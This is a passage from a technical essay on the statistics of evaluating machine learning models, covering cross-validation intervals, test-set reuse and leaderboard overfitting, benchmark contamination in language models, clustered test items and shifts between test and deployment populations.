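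apart from a correction to $\tau$ that is negligible when $N$ is large. Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest risk that any model could have on this population. If the loss has no maximum, the power is at most $\delta$, which one could achieve by ignoring the data and certifying at random.

The table gives the limit for $\delta = 0.05$ and a classification problem with $R_{\max} = 1$.

| Available examples per training example, $N/m$ | Method risk 0%, threshold 50% | Method risk 5%, threshold 10% |
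|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 100% | 15% |
| 50 | 100% | 75% |

If there is only enough data to train a learning method once, we have at most a 10% chance of certifying that the method does better than a coin flip, even if it always returns a perfect classifier. A modest number of extra examples would still be enough to show that the one fitted classifier is excellent.

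The reason is that a method can have a rare flaw. Suppose a flawed method returns the same classifier as the perfect method unless its training sample contains a particular odd example, in which case it returns a classifier that gets everything wrong. Let the odd example be common enough to appear in exactly half of all training samples of size $m$. The flawed method then has a risk of 50%, so a valid test may certify it with probability at most $\delta$. But if $N = m$, the available data lack the odd example half the time, and the tester then sees exactly what the perfect method would have produced. A test that certified the perfect method with probability above $2\delta$ would therefore certify the flawed one with probability above $\delta$. With $N = 2m$, the odd example is missing a quarter of the time and the limit is $4\delta$. Invented data do not help, because the tester cannot guess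 the odd example among infinitely many.

A simple procedure comes close to the limit. It splits the data into batches of $m+1$ examples, trains on $m$ of them, scores the model on the one left over, and counts the mistakes. Each batch gives an independent 0-1 loss whose expected value is exactly the method risk, so the count has a binomial distribution. Luo and Barber show that the power of a test based on this count nearly equals the upper bound when the loss is 0-1, the number of batches is not too large and $R_{\max}$ is near 1. Without assumptions, no scheme of resampling or simulation can do much better, even though this one may train a model on 10,000 examples and score it on only one. Showing with 80% power that a method's risk is below 10% takes roughly 180 batches if the true risk is 5%. The crude spam filter has enough data for this, since 10,000 messages make 476 batches of 21.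 A method that trains on 10,000 examples would need about 1.8 million examples.

The same kind of limit applies to comparing two methods. When $N$ is about $m$, the probability of correctly certifying that a new method is better than an old one is at most about $2\delta$, however much better it is. Training both methods once on a public dataset and comparing the resulting models on a held-out part gives good evidence about the two models but very little about the methods, without some assumption about how the methods behave on other samples.

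### Why assuming stability rarely helps

Stability seems the natural thing to assume. Let $\beta_2$ be the root mean square change in the loss on a new example when one training example is removed. For a deterministic algorithm, Luo and Barber show that

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(R(A_S) - \bar R_m(A))^2\big]} \le \sqrt{m}\,\beta_2,$$

which follows from the Efron-Stein inequality. If $\beta_2$ is far below $1/\sqrt{m}$, every training sample gives nearly the same risk. A test set for one model then also measures the method. With 10,000 examples and $\beta_2 = 0.0001$, the typical difference between the two risks is at most one percentage point.

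Assuming only that $\beta_2$ is at most $2M/\sqrt{m}$, or any larger number, leaves the limit on a test's power unchanged. For 10,000 examples and the 0-1 loss, $2M/\sqrt{m}$ is 0.02, which means that in four cases out of 10,000, removing one training example changes whether the prediction for a new example is right. Most people would call such an algorithm very stable, but the flawed method in the proof is just as stable by this measure, because removing a random example rarely removes the odd one. Luo and Barber conclude that either the algorithm is so stable that the two risks practically coincide, or stability does not help at all.

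Uniform stability is a stronger condition than a small $\beta_2$. If $\beta$ is $1/m$, as it is for a strongly regularized method, then $\beta_2$ is at most $1/m$ and the algorithm is in the very stable regime. So wherever the 2002 theorem gives a narrow margin for the fitted model's risk, that risk is also close to the method risk.

### Certifying stability from data

The 2002 theorem requires a value of $\beta$. For ridge regression, a proof gives one. For an algorithm too complicated to analyse, one can remove an example, fit the model again, and measure how much the predictions change, but Kim and Barber (2021) showed in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* that this can establish little.

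A much weaker property than uniform stability is that removing one training example changes the prediction for a new input by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $p$. A valid black-box test wrongly certifies this property with probability at most $\delta$. If there is only enough data for one training sample of the size of interest, the power of any such test is at most $\delta/(1-p)$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.1$ this is 5.6%, even for an algorithm whose predictions never change. A power of 80% would take about 27 times as much data as the algorithm trains on.

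When there is only enough data for one training sample, the best stability test is again the simplest, which fits the model twice, once with all the examples and once with one left out. Further runs on bootstrapped or simulated samples cannot add power. Knowing that the algorithm returns only linear functions, or even only constants, hardly helps, because how the algorithm chooses among them is still unknown. The proof assumes uncountably many possible inputs or outputs, so it does not fully cover data with few possible values. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the analysis to testers with a limited computing budget, and again finds stability hard to test.

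Uniform stability is even harder to estimate from experiments. Because it is a worst case over all samples, Kim and Barber call it unsuitable for statistical inference. A single pair of samples with a larger change can refute a claimed value of $\beta$, but no number of experiments can confirm it. So if the algorithm is opaque, estimating $\beta$ from trial runs and putting the estimate into the 2002 theorem's formula does not give a guarantee. The value has to come from the construction of the algorithm, or from wrapping it in a procedure such as subbagging, which is stable whatever algorithm it wraps. The alternative is to set aside a test set.

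### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation is a compromise for when there are too few examples to set aside a test set. $K$-fold cross-validation splits the $m$ examples into $K$ equal parts (often ten), fits a model on all but one part, computes its loss on each example in the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The estimate is the average of all $m$ losses. When $K = m$, it is called the leave-one-out error.

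Most users want to know the risk of the final model, fitted to all $m$ examples. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, found that the cross-validation estimate is closer to the method risk. Their proof is for ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise of constant variance. For given inputs, the fitted model's true error then depends on the data only through the estimated coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. Classical theory shows that these coefficients and residuals are independent. So cross-validation on new outputs collected for the same inputs would estimate your model's risk just as well as cross-validation on your own data.

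This independence is exact only for that model. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the fitted model's risk, and with regularization the estimate followed that risk weakly. The distinction between judging a fitted model and judging a learning method matters when the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples. It matters less when there are many more examples than parameters, because models fitted to different samples then have nearly the same risk.

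The usual confidence interval around a cross-validation estimate also wrongly treats the $m$ losses as independent, using their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{m}$ as the standard error. The losses are correlated because every example is used for both training and testing. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a sparse logistic regression to 90 observations with 1,000 features, of which four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. With ordinary least squares and only 20 features, the usual intervals were still poor until there were about 400 observations.

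*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) checked nominal 95% intervals from cross-validation on about 1,800 real datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and decision trees. The intervals contained the true value only about 55% of the time. The paper attributes this to overlap between training sets, which makes the intervals about 1.7 times too narrow. If the errors were normally distributed, intervals that narrow would still have coverage near 75%, so the overlap is probably not the whole explanation.

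Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that the variance of the cross-validation estimate has no unbiased estimator based on a single run, so no formula applied to one run can fully solve the problem. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation. They set one part of the data aside, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare the estimate with the average loss on the held-out part. The mean squared difference, minus the sampling variance of that average loss, estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. In a simulation like the one with 90 observations, nested intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones and failed to contain the fitted model's risk 13% of the time, compared with 28%. With ten parts and the 200 random splits they used, the procedure fits 20,000 models, which is too many if each one takes a lot of computation to train.

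Whether the simple interval is right, and for which quantity, depends on stability. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, connects the cross-validation estimate to the risk of the final model by a chain of approximations. The estimate is close to the average risk of the $K$ models fitted during cross-validation. That average is close to the method risk for the smaller training size, $m(K-1)/K$. The method risk for that size is close to the method risk for size $m$, which in turn is close to the risk of the final model. Each approximation requires some form of stability and adds some error.

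The usual interval for the average risk of the $K$ models is correct in large samples if replacing one training example changes the loss on a new example by much less than $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ in root mean square. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, over new examples, of the loss averaged over training samples. But the model deployed in practice is the final one, fitted to all the examples. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a benchmark study of such methods, reports that exact coverage in large samples has so far been proved only for models fitted to fewer than all the examples. Intervals for the final model rest on heuristic adjustments.

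When we compare two methods by cross-validation, $\sigma$ refers to the difference between their losses. If the two fitted models are similar, this difference varies little between examples, so the condition is much harder to meet. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) shows this with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The comparison was unstable even though each method was stable individually, and the intervals had accurate coverage for the error of one Lasso fit but far too little for the difference between two.

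### When the fitted model is what matters

None of this is a reason to distrust an ordinary test score. Someone about to deploy a model wants to know how often that model will be wrong, and the models that other training samples would have produced are irrelevant. Luo and Barber say that neither question is more important in general, because an analyst who deploys a model will usually ask about the model, while a researcher who proposes a new method will ask about the method. *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (2025) addresses the analyst's question. It develops a way to bound the risk of a given predictor that requires only the ability to refit the method on altered data.

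With large language models, the question is usually how accurate one particular fitted model is. A company trains a model at great expense, and millions of people use it. Its score on 10,000 fresh questions is direct evidence of its accuracy. The method risk matters when the company attributes a two-point gain to a new training recipe or expects the next run to reproduce it.

Someone who trains the same method repeatedly may still not need to know the method risk. Suppose that a mail provider retrains the crude spam filter every month on 20 new messages. Over ten years, about 35 of the 120 filters will have a risk of 18%. If the provider tests each filter on 1,000 fresh messages and rejects those with a test error above 14%, then by Hoeffding's inequality it will reject a filter with a risk of 18% at least 95% of the time. After a rejection, it can train again on another 20 messages, without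 ever estimating the method risk of 12.3%.

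## Test sets that have been used before

The margin for a test set assumes that nobody used the test examples to build or choose the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. In practice, researchers compare many models on the same public test set and use the results to design the next model.

### The best of many models

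Suppose a team trains 1,000 spam filters, scores them all on the same 10,000 messages, and keeps the best. If every filter classifies exactly 90% of all mail correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the winner will typically score about 91%, because it was the luckiest on these messages. The usual 95% interval around that score runs from 90.4% to 91.5%, which does not include the true accuracy of 90%.

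The correction is simple. By Hoeffding's inequality, any one score is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of $k$ scores is that far off is at most the sum of the $k$ separate probabilities, which is known as the union bound:

$$P\big(\text{some } f_i \text{ has } |R_{\text{test}}(f_i) - R(f_i)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

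Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the margin

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for a hundred and 3.0 for a million. It covers all $k$ scores at once, so it covers the selected model's score however that model was chosen. Reducing the margin to 1.4 points for a million models would take about 47,000 test examples.

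The models may resemble one another in any way, but the team must have fixed all of them before seeing the test examples. $k$ has to count every model the team could have chosen, including unpublished ones.

### Models designed after seeing earlier scores

If the team uses the first scores to design later models, the union bound over $k$ models no longer applies, because the final model depends on the test examples and was not on a list fixed before they were drawn. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how inaccurate the scores can become, using an attack that requires no knowledge of the problem.

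In a competition, participants submit yes-or-no labels for $n$ test examples and learn what share of them is right. An attacker first submits $k$ lists of random labels. With 4,000 examples, the scores of these lists scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The attacker keeps the lists that scored above 50%, which are right 50.6% of the time on average. For the final submission, the attacker gives each example the label that most of the kept lists give it. Each kept list matches the correct labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. But the final list is still built from random guesses, so the same method would be right only half the time on new examples.

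While the overstatement is small, it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The table gives the approximate score of the final list for 4,000 test examples. For comparison, the last column gives the union-bound margin for the same number of models fixed in advance.

| Random lists submitted | Reported accuracy (true value 50%) | Margin for as many fixed models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 3.2 points |
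| 1,000 | 61.1% | 3.6 points |
| 4,000 | 71.4% | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 81.4% | 4.0 points |

Blum and Hardt ran the attack against the scoring rule of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The reported error on the 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard fell as the number of submissions grew, while the error on 8,000 other labels stayed at one half.

An analyst can overfit a test set by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates this with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout (test) examples and 10,000 input variables, none of them related to the label. The analyst keeps the variables whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is not tiny in either, then builds a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout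 set, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new examples. Each check of a variable against the holdout set passes a little information about the holdout labels into the classifier, even though the check seems like a precaution.

### Two remedies from 2015

One way to limit the damage is to reveal less in the reported scores. If everything a participant has learned from the test set fits into $b$ bits, the participant can end up with at most $2^b$ different models, and the union bound applies to all of them. In the attack, each random list yields one useful bit, namely whether it scored above 50%. With $b = k$, the margin grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, as does the attack's overstatement.

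Blum and Hardt's Ladder keeps $b$ small. It shows participants a new score only if it beats their previous best by at least a fixed step, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of 7 points, a participant's score can change at most 15 times, however many models they submit. A full record of the exchange therefore needs to list only the submissions that changed the score and the new scores, which takes about 260 bits for 1,000 submissions and 420 bits for a million.

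With 4,000 test examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula in Blum and Hardt's proof puts the best score on the leaderboard within 22 points of the true accuracy after 1,000 submissions and within 26 points after a million. These margins are too wide to be useful, but they grow only slowly with the number of submissions. In the experiments, a version of the Ladder that chooses its own step with a significance test did far better. Even under an attack adapted to it, its error was no larger than expected from the best of $k$ random lists. The Ladder does not protect against a participant with many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

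Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, a method that gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. For each model, it compares the average loss on the training set with the average loss on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. It also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with the useless variables, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about four points.

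In theory, the number of models that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit, but the constants are very large. Checking 1,000 models to within five percentage points at $\delta = 0.05$ would take about seven million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, about 2,100 examples would be enough. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

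The noise makes Thresholdout differentially private, so replacing one example can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. Thresholdout is therefore also stable, a weaker property that limits only the change in the loss.

Each step of an analysis can be stable while the combination is not. Suppose that a procedure reports an average to twelve decimal places, and the analyst fits model A if the last digit is odd and model B if it is even. Replacing one example barely changes the average, but it can change the last digit and therefore the whole model. Dwork and colleagues point out that earlier stability conditions, including Bousquet and Elisseeff's, have this weakness. Differential privacy avoids it because the noise hides the last digits. Anything that the analyst computes from a private output is just as private, and over several steps the values of $\epsilon$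 at worst add up, so ten steps with $\epsilon = 0.002$ each are together private with $\epsilon = 0.02$.

Dwork and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality to prove that differential privacy limits overfitting. Replacing one holdout example changes the logarithm of the probability of any given output by at most $\epsilon$, so this logarithm is nearly the same for almost all holdout sets. The output therefore reveals little about which holdout set produced it. For example, if an analyst chooses a model by a procedure with $\epsilon = 0.02$ and 10,000 holdout examples, the holdout score overstates the model's accuracy by two percentage points or more with probability at most $3e^{-4}$, or 5.5%. For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's bound is $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%.

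### What years of reuse did in practice

By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same two image classification tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, while the sampling error was only about one point. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

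The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. If the drops came from adaptation to the old images, these models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Each one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 points on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Models near 100% have less room to fall, but Recht and colleagues also convert accuracies into standard deviations on a normal curve, which removes most of this effect. The best CIFAR-10 model, at 98.4%, and a much older method, at 85.6%, both lost about 0.45 standard deviations.

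The more likely cause is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test that differed in how often crowd workers had matched the images to their labels. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points lower than on the old test to 2.1 points higher. Still, they concede that their data cannot rule out that reuse lowered the true accuracy of all the models by about the same amount.

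Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random. Participants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the overall trend was far from equality in only one, and its split was not properly random. Two others had large gaps between the two scores among their best submissions, one with a public test set of 90 examples and the other with data from only seven people.

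There were small signs of adaptation. Gaps too large to come from a random split were most common among the top submissions. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test examples, the best public scores were about one point too high. On a yes-or-no problem of the same size, the random-list attack could have inflated a score by about 14 points.

People have done much less damage by reusing test sets than the theory allows, for several possible reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only ask whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that models trained in similar ways make similar mistakes, so a thousand of them offer far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) notes that having many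 classes also helps. It studied automatic searches for the best training settings, which reuse the same validation data many times, and found no harm from overfitting to that data in about 60% of the searches.

I think the evidence from 2019 is strong for the situation it covers, where the test labels are secret and model builders are mostly trying to solve the problem, but language models are often tested under different conditions.

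### Private tests on language model leaderboards

On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

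To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score has a 95% interval of about 20 points on either side, so a 17-point gap can easily arise by chance. A company that is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from this variation. If 27 identical copies had intervals of this width and independent errors, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

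Real variants differ, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The paper's simulated gains are hard to rely on because they are about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Outsiders do not know how many variants a company tried, so they cannot set $k$ in the union bound. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead calculates how many hidden tries a published lead could survive. The answer depends on how similar the variants' scores are. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

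They then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 395 models give 394 claims that a model is better than the one ranked just below it. Even without correction for selection, only three of these leads were statistically significant, and one of the three is no longer significant if the developer tried three or more variants. Near-ties between neighbours are unavoidable in a list this long, so the result does not cast doubt on large differences, but moving up one place is almost never good evidence of a better model.

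### Test questions in the training data

If a test question was in the training data, the model's score on it is a training error, which for a large network can be far from the true error. A longer test does not help if its questions have leaked too. A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorized a fifth of the questions will score about 68%, whether the test has 1,000 questions or a million.

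Developers collect training text from the web, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that this text can include benchmark files as well as blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people copy new benchmarks into code repositories and forums so quickly that developers cannot reliably exclude them. Some developers also train on test questions on purpose.

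Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a leaked test set in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as they did with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. The models had only memorized the solutions, and the gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

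It is hard to say what this implies for a large commercial model. For the largest model in the experiment, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than is likely from an accidental leak. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest had only 344 million parameters.

In a second experiment, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used existing models with 7 and 31 billion parameters and 2,048 invented programming tasks. Each task offered four possible values, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that the task did not mention. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the fact and the other had not. The copies that had not seen the fact were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing.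 Those that had seen it scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the type of task.

This time, almost all of the gain remained after rewording, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained after changes to the structure of the task. The results probably differ because Schaeffer and colleagues' models had memorized a long text word for word, while Singh's had learned a short fact that they could use however the question was phrased. Rewording a benchmark therefore removes some of the advantage from a leak, but a model that does equally well on the reworded questions may still have seen the answers.

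## Dependent examples, changed populations and scores that are not averages

A test set's margin of error is calculated as if its examples were independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by design, even if nobody has reused or leaked them. A reading test has several questions about one passage, a mathematics test fills one template with different numbers, and a robot test repeats one task in different rooms. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong at once. So 1,000 questions about 100 passages give a less precise estimate of its accuracy than 1,000 questions about 1,000 passages.

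### The design effect

Suppose that $n$ test examples come in clusters of size $c$. Each loss has variance $\sigma^2$, two losses in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, and losses in different clusters are independent. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A cluster contributes $c$ variances and $c(c-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, so the sum of its losses has variance

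$$c\sigma^2 + c(c-1)\rho\sigma^2 = c\sigma^2\,[1 + (c-1)\rho].$$

There are $n/c$ independent clusters, and dividing their total by $n$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{test}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (c-1)\rho].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the **design effect**. Dividing $n$ by it gives the **effective sample size**, the number of independent examples that would be equally informative. This equals $n$ if $\rho = 0$ and falls to the number of clusters if $\rho = 1$.

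The humanoid robot test from Artificial Analysis has ten tasks with ten new scenes each. If we use it to estimate how well a model would do on household and industrial tasks in general, each task is a cluster with $c = 10$. If $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, and the 100 episodes are equivalent to about 18 independent episodes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate of 61%, a margin of 1.96 standard errors grows from 9.6 percentage points to 22.

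A correlation of 0.5 is realistic here. GPT-6.2 Astra always completed four of the ten tasks, never completed the laundry, and succeeded in 21 of the 50 episodes on the other five tasks. Even if it did equally well on all five, the usual estimate of $\rho$ would be about 0.46, and any differences among them would raise it.

Adding scenes would barely help, because with ten tasks the effective sample size can never exceed $10/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, even a thousand scenes per task would count as fewer than 20 independent episodes. McDiarmid's inequality, applied with the ten tasks as the independent variables, gives a guarantee that holds whatever the correlation. Replacing one task changes the success rate by at most a tenth, which gives a margin of 43 points.

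*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates its questions from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a rule was 0.90. This gives a design effect of about 40, so roughly 5,000 questions count as about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error at 75% accuracy grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

### Intervals for clustered examples

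In practice nobody needs to know $\rho$ in advance, because the clustered standard error that Miller recommends estimates the effect from the scores themselves. With $s_i$ for the score on question $i$ and $\bar s$ for the average, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters } g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another and unrelated ones partly cancel. The table shows Miller's standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, and the effective sample sizes calculated from them.

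| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | about 2,800 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | about 700 |

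DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives less precise estimates. Miller concludes that the published intervals for Meta's Llama 3 models on reading tests are probably too narrow.

The formula needs many clusters, because it estimates the variation between clusters from those in the test. For the robot test, treating each task's success rate as one observation gives a standard error of at least 11 points. Ten observations give only a rough estimate of this error, so the interval should use 2.26 standard errors, from Student's t-distribution, instead of 1.96, which makes the margin at least 26 points. The calculation also assumes that the ten tasks resemble a random sample of the tasks of interest, although Artificial Analysis picked them.

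Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly intervals can fail with few clusters. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different details. Qiu ran a small language model on a large pool of these problems, then drew many 100-problem tests from the pool. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template. When the problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, so a ten-point gap between two models on such a test can be noise.

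In the ten-template tests, the ordinary 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool only 51% of the time. A cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole templates from the test, raised this to 85%. Qiu did the same with 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 software repositories. When the tasks came from two repositories, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 53%. With one repository it was zero, because every resample was identical.

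Qiu proposes estimating $\rho$ from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the ordinary margin of error by $\sqrt{1 + (c-1)\rho}$. For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with 15 source questions gave $\rho = 0.74$, and the corrected intervals had 93–98% coverage on the clustered tests. Because $\rho$ is so high, adding templates helps more than adding problems per template. Going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

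Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors give intervals that are too narrow on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, which varies around the overall accuracy by an amount the model estimates. It was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size they simulated. However, the simulated data came from the same kind of model, so the test favoured it.

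### Repeated runs of the same questions

Several answers to one question also form a cluster. Here $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions, which is $1/3$ in Miller's worked example. At that value, asking each of 100 questions ten times gives 1,000 answers but an effective sample size of only $1000/(1 + 9/3) = 250$. More repetitions cannot raise it above 300, whereas 1,000 different questions would give 1,000. Treating the 1,000 repeated answers as independent makes the interval half as wide as it should be.

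Correlations can be much higher. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, trials of the same task had a correlation of 0.48, so five trials would count as only 1.7 independent ones. *ClawsBench* therefore averages the trials of each task and resamples whole tasks for its intervals. When a language model grades the same answer repeatedly, its ratings are even more correlated, and it mostly repeats its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings counted as 1.12 independent ones for the most correlated model and 1.81 for the least. Doubling the number of ratings raised the first figure by less than 0.01 and the second to 1.89.

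These problems do not arise when the goal is to measure accuracy on a fixed list of questions, because the choice of questions then adds no variation. NIST points out that the ordinary interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the fixed list, but valid for generalized accuracy, which concerns similar questions in general. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design with 26 tasks and three runs of each, reports an interval computed by resampling both tasks and runs, which is wider than the interval that leaves out the variation between tasks.

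Repeated runs are much more useful in a paired comparison of two models, where much of the variation between questions cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, after pairing, the randomness of the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question can detect differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to 2–4 points.

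### When the population of use is different

Even with independent examples, the score concentrates near the accuracy on the population they were drawn from. The crude spam filter, for example, has a risk of 10% on the original server, where 20% of messages contain links. Its error rate is 30% on messages with links and 5% on messages without. If these rates stay the same at a company where half of all messages contain links, the filter's risk there is $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 17.5\%$. A test on a million messages from the original server would still give about 10%, which is 7.5 points too low for the company.

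If the error rates within the two groups stay the same, the tester can correct for this by reweighting: measuring the error rate separately for messages with and without links, then averaging the two using the company's proportions. The correction makes the test less precise because only about 2,000 of the 10,000 messages from the original server contain links, and these now account for half the estimate. The standard error is about 0.53 points, the same as with 5,200 messages from the company itself.

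Reweighting fails if the company's spammers write more convincing messages without links, because the 5% no longer holds. Without any assumption about where the errors fall, the risk can change by up to $M$ times the share of examples that must be replaced to turn one population into the other. Here that share is 30%, so the risk can change by up to 30 percentage points.

The robot test's score also depends on its mix of tasks, which all have the same weight. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 90 episodes outside the laundry task. For a user who wanted laundry done half the time, the same results imply a success rate of 34%.

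Qiu measured a shift of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, using the published results of 129 AI systems. If a team saves money by testing only on tasks from a few randomly chosen repositories, small repositories are as likely to be chosen as large ones, although they supply far fewer of the 500 tasks. The average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. Averaging over more such draws would reduce the scatter but not the shift. Grouping the tasks by difficulty and weighting the groups to match the full benchmark removed most of the shift.

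That repair was possible because Qiu knew the composition of both populations. When all 40 tasks must come from a single repository, nine of the twelve repositories are too small to be chosen, and weighting cannot correct for tasks that had no chance of selection. The change from a benchmark to real use is usually harder to describe. Even the careful ImageNet replication probably has harder images than the original.

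*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises outside evaluators to use prompts, interaction styles and tasks that approximate real use as far as practical. It also recommends a diverse set of test items, which reduces the effect of quirks that items share. This is sensible, but the document does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator who follows the advice will have a better sample and will still need to work out how many independent examples the sample contains.

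### Scores that one example can move a long way

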